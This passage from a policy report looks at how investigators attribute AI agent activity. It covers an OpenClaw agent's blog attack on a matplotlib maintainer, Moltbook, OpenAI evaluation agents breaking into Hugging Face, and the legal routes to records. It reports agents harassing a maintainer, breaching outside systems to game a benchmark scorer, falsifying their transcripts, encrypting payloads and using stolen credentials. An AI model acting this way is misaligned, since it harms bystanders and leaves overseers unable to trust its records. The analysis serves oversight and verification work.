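MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent running continuously on its owner's machine. A text file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and both the owner and the agent can edit it.

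In February 2026, the agent MJ Rathbun used its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, to submit a small speed improvement to matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project requires a human to be involved in new code and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the attack to February 11.

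The software was easy to identify. Willison (2026) noticed that the account's profile had a string of crustacean emoji, a common joke among OpenClaw users. The agent also described itself as an OpenClaw agent, though a person could have faked both signs.

Finding the operator was much harder. Shambaugh described the search in follow-up posts to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Days after the attack, nobody had claimed the agent, so he asked readers for statistics on its GitHub activity. One of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the data. Shambaugh's next post reported that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in.

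Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that no single person was doing the work by hand, but the operator could still have ordered the attack with a one-line instruction and left the agent to carry it out. He also tried to analyze the times of day when the agent was active, but it was mostly responding to other people, so the pattern seemed to reflect when American users were awake. Working hours were a clue to the operators of Doppelganger and GTG-1002, but the active hours of an agent that answers strangers may only reflect where those strangers live.

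Shambaugh then asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. To prove control of one of the agent's accounts while staying anonymous, a claimant would send him a unique key and then post the same key from that account.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, six days after the attack, and called the project a social experiment. According to the statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces with Shambaugh's analysis, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders and blog often. The operator supervised it day to day with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering or reviewing the attack. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so no provider had a full record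 of its work.

The operator posted the statement on the agent's blog, which showed control of the blog much as the key would have. The rest is harder to verify. The statement included the agent's SOUL.md, with lines like "Don't stand down". This copy matched a version the agent had published, apart from a few missing lines at the end, but the operator could edit the blog, so the two copies aren't independent. Small differences in the writing are better evidence of two authors. The operator's post had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight apostrophes.

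Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Within the 75% case, he couldn't tell whether the operator or the agent had added the combative lines to SOUL.md. The logs that could test his estimates may no longer exist. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server.

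Forensic work let outsiders identify the product and form a plausible account of how the agent ran, but they did not learn the operator's name. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them. GitHub or the server company could probably have found out more, but he had no power to demand their records.

### Who was behind Moltbook's agents

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. An OpenClaw owner joins by installing a file that tells the agent to visit the site regularly. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that every 30 minutes the agent downloads and follows a list of steps from Moltbook's server, which can include checking the feed and commenting. Some of the agents' apparent initiative therefore came from the platform. Registering takes a single request with no log-in, and a person is then supposed to verify the agent by email and a post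 on X.

The count of about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents came from a security failure. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that its researchers found a database key in the code the site sends to every visitor. Such keys can be harmless if the database restricts what they open, but Moltbook had set no restrictions, so the key gave access to every table, including one listing the agents' owners. Wiz reported the problem on January 31, and Moltbook closed the last gap a few hours later.

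The resulting average of 88 agents per owner probably doesn't describe a typical owner, since anyone could register thousands of agents with a simple loop. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, counted about 39,500 accounts that had posted by February 13, fewer than 3% of the registered total. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) later reported just over 200,000 human-verified agents.

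Outsiders could have closely estimated the number of owners without the leak. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found that 17,745 of 20,894 posting agents, or 85%, were publicly linked to an owner's account on X. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, counted 18,651 different owner accounts. But 31% of those accounts had no followers, and another 7% had names that looked automatically generated, so links to them reveal less about the owners.

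Neither count shows who wrote the posts. Wiz found that a person could post as an agent by sending the site an ordinary web request. For that reason, the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly, quoted in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, called human authorship "close to impossible to measure."

### A timing test for autonomy

Li tried to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones by how regularly they posted. He divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean of 4 hours but a standard deviation of 6, so they give a score of 1.5. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous, because OpenClaw wakes its agents on a schedule, and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

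Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were ambiguous. Shambaugh misquoted the 54.8% figure as the share of Moltbook activity that came from humans posing as bots. It is a share of accounts, and it excludes the 82% of authors who posted fewer than five times.

The test has serious problems. Li assumed that agents check the site at intervals of four hours or more, whereas *Form Without Function* found 30-minute checks. An agent that checked every half hour and posted after a random one in ten checks would score about 0.95 with no human involvement. If its owner's laptop were asleep overnight, the score could easily exceed 1. A scripted bot posting the same advertisement every four hours would score close to zero and count as autonomous, even though no model was making decisions.

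Li did not know for certain how any of the accounts were operated, so he validated the test mainly with a 44-hour shutdown of the platform, after which every agent needed new log-in credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li concluded that human-operated agents had returned first, but elsewhere in the paper he writes that the scheduled agents resumed before human operators did.

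The shutdown may also have created some of the irregularity. Li describes removing only gaps of less than a second, so the shutdown presumably stayed in the calculation. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score about 1.6, and the test would classify it as human-influenced because the website had been down.

Li's evidence on four of the busiest accounts is much stronger. They wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of his data, almost all on February 5. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to do this on 877 posts, so one party probably ran all four. The timing doesn't show whether a model or a script chose where to comment.

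### Human steering and claims of autonomy

In these cases the public record was good evidence that a person wasn't doing everything by hand. It didn't rule out that a person had chosen among drafts, as Ayrey did, or had given a single order. This wouldn't matter for some AI rules, since a ban on general-purpose agents could also cover closely supervised ones. But to enforce a ban on only fully autonomous agents, an inspector would need the operator's messages to the agent.

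People also disagree about what human involvement implies. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that calls the site "more puppetry than autonomy" because people set up the agents and write their prompts. 10a Labs agrees that people configure the agents but points out that the agents, once running, post continuously and react to one another, with results that no single person controls. Both descriptions can be true of the same agent, since an owner may write its personality and later have no idea what it posts.

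Several claims of autonomy on Moltbook came from people promoting products. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher traced three viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Li also describes a cryptocurrency token that rose 1,800% amid the excitement.

Truth Terminal fits this pattern less well. GOAT holders stood to gain if buyers believed the bot acted independently, but Ayrey openly described his own role, and some of the exaggeration came from the press.

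MJ Rathbun's operator had a different reason to stress the agent's independence, which was to avoid blame. Profit was another possible motive, because someone created a RATHBUN token within about two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh thinks unrelated opportunists created it.

An organization hiding an agent program would instead want investigators to believe that employees or ordinary scripts had done the work, so a verifier would have to be skeptical of claims of human control as well as claims of autonomy.

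### Agents that drew attention to themselves

These agents are a poor guide to the traces a covert program would leave, because most were meant to be seen. Truth Terminal existed to post in public, and Moltbook lets people watch its agents. MJ Rathbun's operator told it to blog so that the operator could follow its work without receiving messages.

Even MJ Rathbun would probably have stayed obscure if it hadn't attacked someone. Like takedown reports, the known cases can't show how many similar agents went unnoticed.

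A covert operator could leave out most of what made these cases traceable. Without the blog, the emoji and its description of itself as an OpenClaw agent, MJ Rathbun's public footprint would have been a GitHub account that sent code and comments around the clock.

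## Incidents of 2026 in which laboratory agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The incident was close to an unplanned test of attribution. Hugging Face had to investigate an attacker it knew nothing about, and OpenAI later published an account from its own records, so outsiders can compare the two companies' findings. By contrast, MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous and deleted the server.

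Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. The announcement came a week after the earliest agent activity that the company later recovered. The public learned who ran the agent only when OpenAI came forward.

### The Hugging Face incident by date

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length.

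| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 9 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered, at 02:28 UTC |
| July 11 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face's production servers for the first time |
| July 13 | Last recovered action, at 14:14 UTC |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and blames an autonomous agent system, but names no operator or model |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
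| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes its timeline |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publish separate reports |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion in the same week as the announcement. The detection probably came on July 13, about two days after the agents first took data from its servers. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of these signals exposed the intrusion. The company then changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. The agents were busiest on a Saturday,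 so a warning may well have gone unread over the weekend.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask whether OpenAI was a victim of the attack, which its own agents had finished four days earlier. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this first inquiry to July 16.) If a regulator had asked OpenAI that day whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company could honestly have said no. A verification scheme that relies on declarations would then have received a false one, even though OpenAI wasn't trying to hide anything.

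OpenAI had earlier warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity that responders traced to agents in an evaluation, and on-call staff decided not to stop the run, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. But the warnings concerned OpenAI's own network, and nobody had connected them with an outside victim.

Hugging Face noticed the intruder about two days after July 11 and announced it after five. OpenAI made the connection after nine days and published it after ten. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker as an AI agent framework.

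### What showed that an agent was at work

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions by the agents and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to its animated replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily totals as 3,779 on July 9, then 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. On the busiest day, the agents averaged one recovered action every 11 seconds.

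That volume is good evidence of automation but not of AI agents, because an ordinary scanning program can also send many requests a second. Some of the traffic came from scripts that the agents had written. One script ran on the captured servers, fetched a file of commands from a public dataset every five seconds, and uploaded the results to the same dataset. An observer who saw only those requests would have concluded that they came from a scripted bot.

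The order of the actions is better evidence that a model was choosing them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions failed. After a failure, the intruder looked for another way. In *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, Shivam contrasts these thousands of small, successive decisions with conventional malware, which usually follows fixed instructions. The laboratory studies of web agents had less evidence for recovery from errors than for any other sign, and this attack provides far more.

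Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, noticed that every destructive command the agent sent to a cloud service carried a setting called DryRun, which makes the service only simulate the action. This is odd for an attack, but it isn't strong evidence of a model, because a careful programmer could put the same setting in a script.

The techniques themselves were little help, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) concludes that the operator's techniques were familiar but its speed and autonomy were new.

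The best evidence came from the agents' logs. The agents had been using a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs from this sandbox while it was stopping the intrusion. Investigators used them to reconstruct individual commands and submissions to an evaluation, and to match these to Hugging Face's platform records. The submissions suggested that the intrusion came from AI models under evaluation, because an ordinary attacker would have no reason to submit test answers.

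These logs were hard to read because the agents had split up and encrypted many of their payloads. Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and deciphered most of the payloads. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days. A verification body would need a similar tool ready before an incident.

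### One intruder or seven hundred

The summary of Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent", but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which had access to OpenAI's records, counted roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack. They were among about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside OpenAI.

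Because the agents shared tools, stolen credentials and a base of operations, they could have looked like one intruder from outside. Hugging Face did report a "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes, but one agent can use many sandboxes, so the swarm doesn't show how many agents were involved.

The recovered actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier for identifying the model behind a web agent did poorly after 10 recorded events and reasonably well only after about 100. This is only a rough comparison, because shell commands differ from page clicks. Still, a fingerprinting method that needs a long record of each agent would have worked poorly here, even if someone had first separated the 700 agents' records.

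### What pointed toward a source

Many of the identities in the records belonged to bystanders. The agents used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, including 14 in one public dataset. They worked from the Modal customer's sandbox. They also stored files in an account at another service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", after finding the account's credentials in a public archive of leaked text. An investigator who looked up the account holders would have reached people whose only mistake was exposing their credentials.

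An unreleased OpenAI research prototype carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, carried out some of it. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible when it announced the attack on July 16, and it considered two possibilities, a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

Neither of Hugging Face's guesses covered a developer testing its own model. This is another instance of the open-set problem, since the investigators chose among the kinds of source they already knew. Their guesses were reasonable at the time because most known attacks with AI had used models the attackers could rent or download. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the prototype, so no outsider could have collected samples of its behavior for comparison.

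The choice of target was a much better clue. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. Few criminals would want the solutions to an AI test, so the choice suggested that someone running such a test was responsible.

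The benchmark alone couldn't have identified OpenAI, because other organizations could have been running ExploitGym that week. If 20 were, a verifier with the power to inspect evaluation logs could have checked them all, which is far easier than starting from every possible hacker. An intruder could also steal benchmark files to make an AI developer look guilty.

The agents stored tools and stolen files in public Hugging Face repositories, two of which a threat-monitoring company found during the attack. The company's own account, *Dead drops in public* (SC Media, 2026), describes a catalog of 544 objects that the agents uploaded over about eight and a half hours. One of the tools searched Hugging Face's systems for the names of the benchmark suite and the group that publishes its grading service. The collection also included notes and a session transcript from an AI agent's earlier security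 evaluation.

The company needed no legal powers and no help from either side, which is encouraging for a verifier. However, it published its analysis after OpenAI had come forward, so the significance of these files is much easier to see now than it would have been on July 11. The company also found tools that went well beyond the search for test material, and it warns that no one could tell from the files alone whether this intruder had much broader aims.

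Hugging Face was also slightly wrong about the motive. It inferred from the agent's actions that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could also read the agents' reasoning, found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they feared it would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Hugging Face's logs were enough to connect the attack with an evaluation, which is what matters for attribution, but a verifier who needed to know an agent program's purpose might also need the agents' reasoning.

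### How the two companies made the link

On July 20, OpenAI's responders were investigating what looked like a separate problem on their own network. They found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in the Organization 1 account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion it was investigating. It also reported that its investigation had turned up the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of an OpenAI server that supplied software packages to its agents.

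Each of the three matches has a different weakness. The agents stored stolen credentials in public places, so two different attackers could hold the same ones. OpenAI's agents could, for example, have picked up credentials that somebody else had stolen. The shared storage account is somewhat better evidence, but its credentials had leaked publicly, so others could have used it. The hostname connects Hugging Face's attacker to OpenAI's systems, but an attacker could have planted it. Producing all three would take a strange coincidence or an elaborate frame-up.

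The hostname gave Hugging Face a clue to the operator's identity before OpenAI admitted responsibility, but it isn't clear whether Hugging Face recognized it as OpenAI's. A server's name may not reveal its owner, and a company that suspects a customer of hacking it has good reason to check before saying so publicly.

OpenAI could then check the match against records of its agents' activity. METR provided a partly independent check. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They saw agents planning and carrying out the attack, so the attribution no longer depends on OpenAI's account alone. But OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the report, and the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often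 unreliable. They also say the data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

### The other systems the agents reached

The same agents, and some earlier ones at OpenAI, left traces with several outsiders. The table compares them.

| Outside system | What outsiders held | Who noticed first | Who named OpenAI | Time from first known act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, in May | A new repository and two small programs for relaying web requests, created with other users' tokens | An OpenAI team, which observed forbidden internet access | OpenAI | Three months, until its August report |
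| The Modal customer's sandbox, in July | Commands and logs that the agents left there | Apparently Hugging Face | Modal, a week after OpenAI's public statement | 19 days |
| The account at Organization 1, in July | Uploaded files | Hugging Face and OpenAI, in separate investigations | OpenAI | 11 days, in private |
| Hugging Face's production servers, in July | Platform logs and public repositories | Hugging Face | OpenAI | 10 days |

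The least conspicuous incident took the longest to discover. In May, OpenAI's agents used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up relay programs there. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July attack. Hugging Face had records of the activity because its own servers handled every request, but it had no obvious reason to check them, since the activity would have looked like a few users making ordinary use of their accounts. OpenAI discovered it through an internal investigation.

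On July 28, OpenAI said that its models had broken into accounts at a total of four outside services, which it did not name. Some of the account holders may not have known until OpenAI or the service told them.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic's models breached three outside organizations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The misconfigured evaluations went back to April and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30, so the earliest activity may have gone undisclosed for more than three months.

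One of Anthropic's models also published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anyone can download a package and inspect its code, so it is about as visible as an agent's trace can be. But people publish malicious packages too, and the code doesn't include any prompts its author used. An investigator could find out what the package did much more easily than whether a model had decided to publish it.

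### How often the victim named the developer

Among the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed, I found none in which a victim publicly named the developer first. Hugging Face came closest because it had the hostname. Modal named OpenAI only after OpenAI had named itself.

Three developers are too few to estimate how often victims can identify the developer responsible. If victims could do so half the time, three failures in a row would still happen about one time in eight. Hugging Face also had only a week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's call. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists, and with a few more months investigators might have traced the hostname or obtained records from Modal and Organization 1.

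Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It is an AI company with its own detection models and enough computing power to analyze 17,000 events, and it happened to be able to retrieve the attacker's logs. A hospital or a small shop would probably have recovered much less, and would be less likely to recognize the name of an AI benchmark.

Hugging Face established the first two of the five claims an investigator might want to make, that the activity was automated and that a model was choosing the actions. It could only guess at the product, and couldn't publicly name the operator. The fifth claim, that the operator was hiding a program it should have declared, doesn't really apply. OpenAI told the public that it ran such evaluations, and it didn't know what these agents were doing.

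### Confessions and missing cases

OpenAI's cooperation helped Hugging Face link the incident to it quickly. If OpenAI had found the credentials, deleted its files and said nothing, Hugging Face would still have had the hostname, the Organization 1 account and the benchmark. Those might have raised suspicion, but OpenAI could have replied that someone had planted the hostname or stolen access to its server, and only OpenAI's internal records could have settled the dispute. OpenAI's admission also wasn't entirely voluntary, because by the time the two companies had compared notes on July 20, Hugging Face knew OpenAI was involved.

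A covert program's operator would avoid most of what gave these agents away. It would keep its server names out of outgoing requests, and it wouldn't reuse a storage account across attacks or call a victim for help revoking stolen credentials.

The agents made some effort to conceal their activity. They encrypted payloads, and Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity. METR also found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the benchmark's scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, rather than outside investigators. But an inspector who obtained a transcript by court order could still be misled, even if the company handed over everything honestly, because the falsified entries would be in the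 company's own records. Comparing the transcript with logs the agent couldn't edit, such as those of the website or cloud service it used, would be a sensible precaution.

These incidents were also unusually easy to notice, because breaking into production servers sets off alarms and a company that suffers a break-in has to investigate. Among them, the May activity on Hugging Face came closest to a quiet agent program, and people outside OpenAI know about it only because OpenAI reviewed its own logs two months later.

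## Legal access to platform, payment and network data

OpenAI and Hugging Face voluntarily compared their records after the July attack. If OpenAI had refused, Hugging Face could have asked the other companies involved for their logs, but it could not have compelled them to answer. Anyone investigating a covert agent program will usually need the power to compel disclosure. Existing laws give that power to researchers, regulators, prosecutors and financial intelligence units, each for a particular purpose, but none of these laws was written to verify compliance with an AI agreement.

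### Platform data for researchers in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to get data from online services with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Researchers and non-profit organizations can apply to the company for public data such as posts. For data that outsiders can't see, researchers apply to a national regulator, which normally has to decide within 80 working days, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). If the regulator approves, it sends the company a reasoned request, and the company must provide the data or ask for changes to the request.

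The second route could be very useful. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) lists profile information, relationship networks and individual engagement histories among the data researchers can request. Methods like SybilRank and SynchroTrap need this kind of data, which outsiders have rarely had.

Researchers can request data under the Digital Services Act only if their research concerns a systemic risk in the EU. Harm to public security counts, so a study of covert agents might qualify. Applicants must belong to a research organization, though *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* notes that it can be outside the EU. They must also publish their results free of charge, which would alert the operators of any agents they found.

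The process has been slow so far. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe asking for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected their application in February on five of seven counts. Although they work full time at two universities, they failed to prove that they were researchers because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages.

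Irish practice matters a lot because Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, written after the Irish regulator published guidance in February 2026, reported that the regulator hadn't yet ordered any platform to provide data. By May 19, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

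Researchers have struggled to get even public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing their access to it. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, cites a tracker of researchers' applications to X, none of which led to direct access. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this, although the national regulators' joint board had called the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

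The European Commission designated Reddit and ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026, and they have until January 2027 to comply (National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The designation could help researchers look for experiments on Reddit like the one on r/changemyview. ChatGPT's new duties apply to its search function, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). Researchers would probably still be unable to get data on agents that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

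### The AI Act's powers over model developers

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documentation and any other information needed to check its compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and ask for access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. The Commission has had both powers since August 2, 2026. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

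These powers cover the developer's internal records, so they would complement external footprints. A regulator with a website's logs could ask a developer whether its agents made the visits. An honest company might still give a false answer, as OpenAI's question to Hugging Face on July 17 showed.

The larger gap is in the Act's scope, which excludes military systems and research and testing done before a model goes on the market. It may also exclude models that a company uses only internally. An unreleased prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and lawyers could dispute whether Article 92 applies to such a prototype.

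### Criminal orders across EU borders

Under the e-Evidence Regulation, which began to apply on August 18, 2026 everywhere in the EU except Denmark, a prosecutor in one country can order records directly from a company in another. Prosecutors previously went through the other country's authorities with a mutual legal assistance request. When the Commission proposed the faster system in 2018, it said these requests took ten months on average.

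Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, a company ordered to produce data has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency (McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*). Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible extension of 30. The regulation covers subscriber details, IP addresses, traffic data and content (Bird & Bird's *e–Evidence Regulation*). It applies to internet providers, domain registrars and online marketplaces but excludes financial services, so a prosecutor who wants bank records needs a European Investigation Order, which is slower.

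The legal threshold rises with the sensitivity of the data. Prosecutors investigating any crime can demand to know who holds an account, and ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out* notes that no authority in the company's country reviews such a demand first. For most traffic data and all content, a judge must approve the order, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Attacks on computer systems qualify regardless of the sentence.

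Suppose agents break into a hospital's network through three rented servers, each in a different EU country. The prosecutor has to learn who rented the first server before asking about the second. If every host takes the full ten days allowed, the three requests take a month, and the last host may delete its logs before the prosecutor knows to ask it to keep them.

The EU's e-evidence regulation covers only criminal proceedings, as Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026) explain in *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*. Running an agent that reads public web pages and pays its bills is not a crime, even if the operator has hidden it from a treaty partner. Orders under the regulation also cover only data already in storage, as Bird & Bird notes. Carriers don't normally keep the packet-by-packet recordings that traffic classifiers need, so a prosecutor usually can't get them with an order.

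The new system is also incomplete. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports that in March the Commission started infringement proceedings against 22 member states over the accompanying directive. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still found significant gaps in many countries on the system's first day.

### United States law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs records held by email services, cloud hosts and similar companies. Investigators can use a subpoena to get a customer's name, payment details and the IP addresses used to log in. They need a court order for more detailed logs, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. In practice, they need a warrant for the content of messages, which requires probable cause. They can also make a company preserve records for 90 days, and renew this once, while they seek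 the order.

The Act mostly doesn't cover a shop or an airline that only keeps logs of visits to its own site. With some exceptions, it bars email and cloud companies from volunteering customer records to US authorities, but it doesn't bar them from volunteering records other than content to anyone else. An international verification body could therefore simply ask a company for such records, though the company might well refuse, either to protect its customers' trust or because of privacy law elsewhere.

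The CLOUD Act of 2018 made clear that US providers must produce data they control even if they store it abroad. It also allows agreements under which foreign authorities send orders directly to US companies. The first two, with the United Kingdom and Australia, took effect in 2022 and 2024. Orders under these agreements must concern serious crime and target a specific person, account, device or other identifier, so an order for all accounts that behave like agents wouldn't qualify.

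The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest power of any US body considered here. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer detailed questions about their conduct without suspecting them of an offense. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that the law is not being violated. A verifier investigates for much the same reason. The FTC has used section 6(b) on AI companies twice, in 2024 about their investments and partnerships and in 2025 about companion chatbots. But it can't use the power on banks, and it relies on answers the companies write themselves.

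Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, law enforcement agencies with credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism can have FinCEN send a list of names to thousands of financial institutions. Each institution searches its accounts from the past year and its transactions from the past six months, and reports any match within two weeks. Investigators then need a subpoena to get the records. A search would quickly find every US bank account in the name of Fernhill, the invented shop run by agents, but nobody could lawfully request the search because Fernhill's money is clean.

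Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from liability when they share information with each other about possible money laundering or terrorist financing. If twelve related front companies each used a different bank, the banks could use this protection to identify the group, provided one of them first had a reason to suspect laundering.

### Exchange between financial intelligence units

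Reports of suspicious financial activity stay with the national financial intelligence unit that receives them. The Egmont Group, founded in 1995, connects the units of more than 170 jurisdictions through a secure network. A unit can request information from another or share its own unprompted, but the recipient needs the sender's consent to pass it on. Units can also decline requests and have no binding deadline for answering them.

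A verification body couldn't join the Egmont Group, because only financial intelligence units can. China's unit was not a member when FATF evaluated the country in 2019, and relied on bilateral agreements instead. An agreement on advanced AI would be hard to verify without China.

### Which routes are open to a new verifier

| Instrument | Data | Who can ask | Threshold | Speed | Could a new verification body use it? |
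|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, public data | Posts and other visible data | Independent researchers, including at non-profits | Systemic risk in the EU | "Without undue delay" | Possibly itself |
| DSA, non-public data | Networks, engagement histories | Vetted researchers | Systemic risk, plus strict conditions | 80 working days to decide | Through a university |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Model documents, access to the model | European Commission | Checking compliance, or a systemic risk | Commission sets it | Needs the Commission |
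| e-Evidence | Subscriber, traffic and content data | Prosecutors and judges | A crime, usually a serious one for content | 10 days or 8 hours | Needs a national authority |
| Stored Communications Act | Subscriber data, logs, content | US authorities | From relevance to probable cause | Varies | Needs a national authority, except for volunteered records |
| CLOUD Act agreement | The same, plus live interception | Partner countries' authorities | Serious crime, specific target | Varies | Needs a national authority |
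| FTC section 6(b) | Companies' answers and documents | FTC | No suspicion needed | Often 45 days | Needs the FTC |
| Section 314(a) | Whether a bank has a match | Law enforcement, through FinCEN | Credible evidence of laundering or terrorism | Two weeks | Needs a national authority |
| Section 314(b) | Customer information | Banks, from each other | Possible laundering or terrorism | Voluntary | No |
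| Egmont Group | Suspicion reports, bank data | Financial intelligence units | Link to laundering, underlying crimes or terrorism | No binding deadline | Needs a national unit |

Most of the fast legal routes to this data require a suspected crime. If a country made it an offense to hide an agent program, with a maximum sentence of at least three years, its prosecutors could use e-Evidence orders, warrants and CLOUD Act agreements. However, a second EU country could refuse to enforce an e-Evidence order for traffic data or content if the conduct wasn't a crime there. Section 314(a) would become available only if the new offense also counted as a predicate offense for money laundering.

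This would still leave the verifier relying on national prosecutors, and a government running the program itself is unlikely to prosecute it.

### Payment messages from SWIFT

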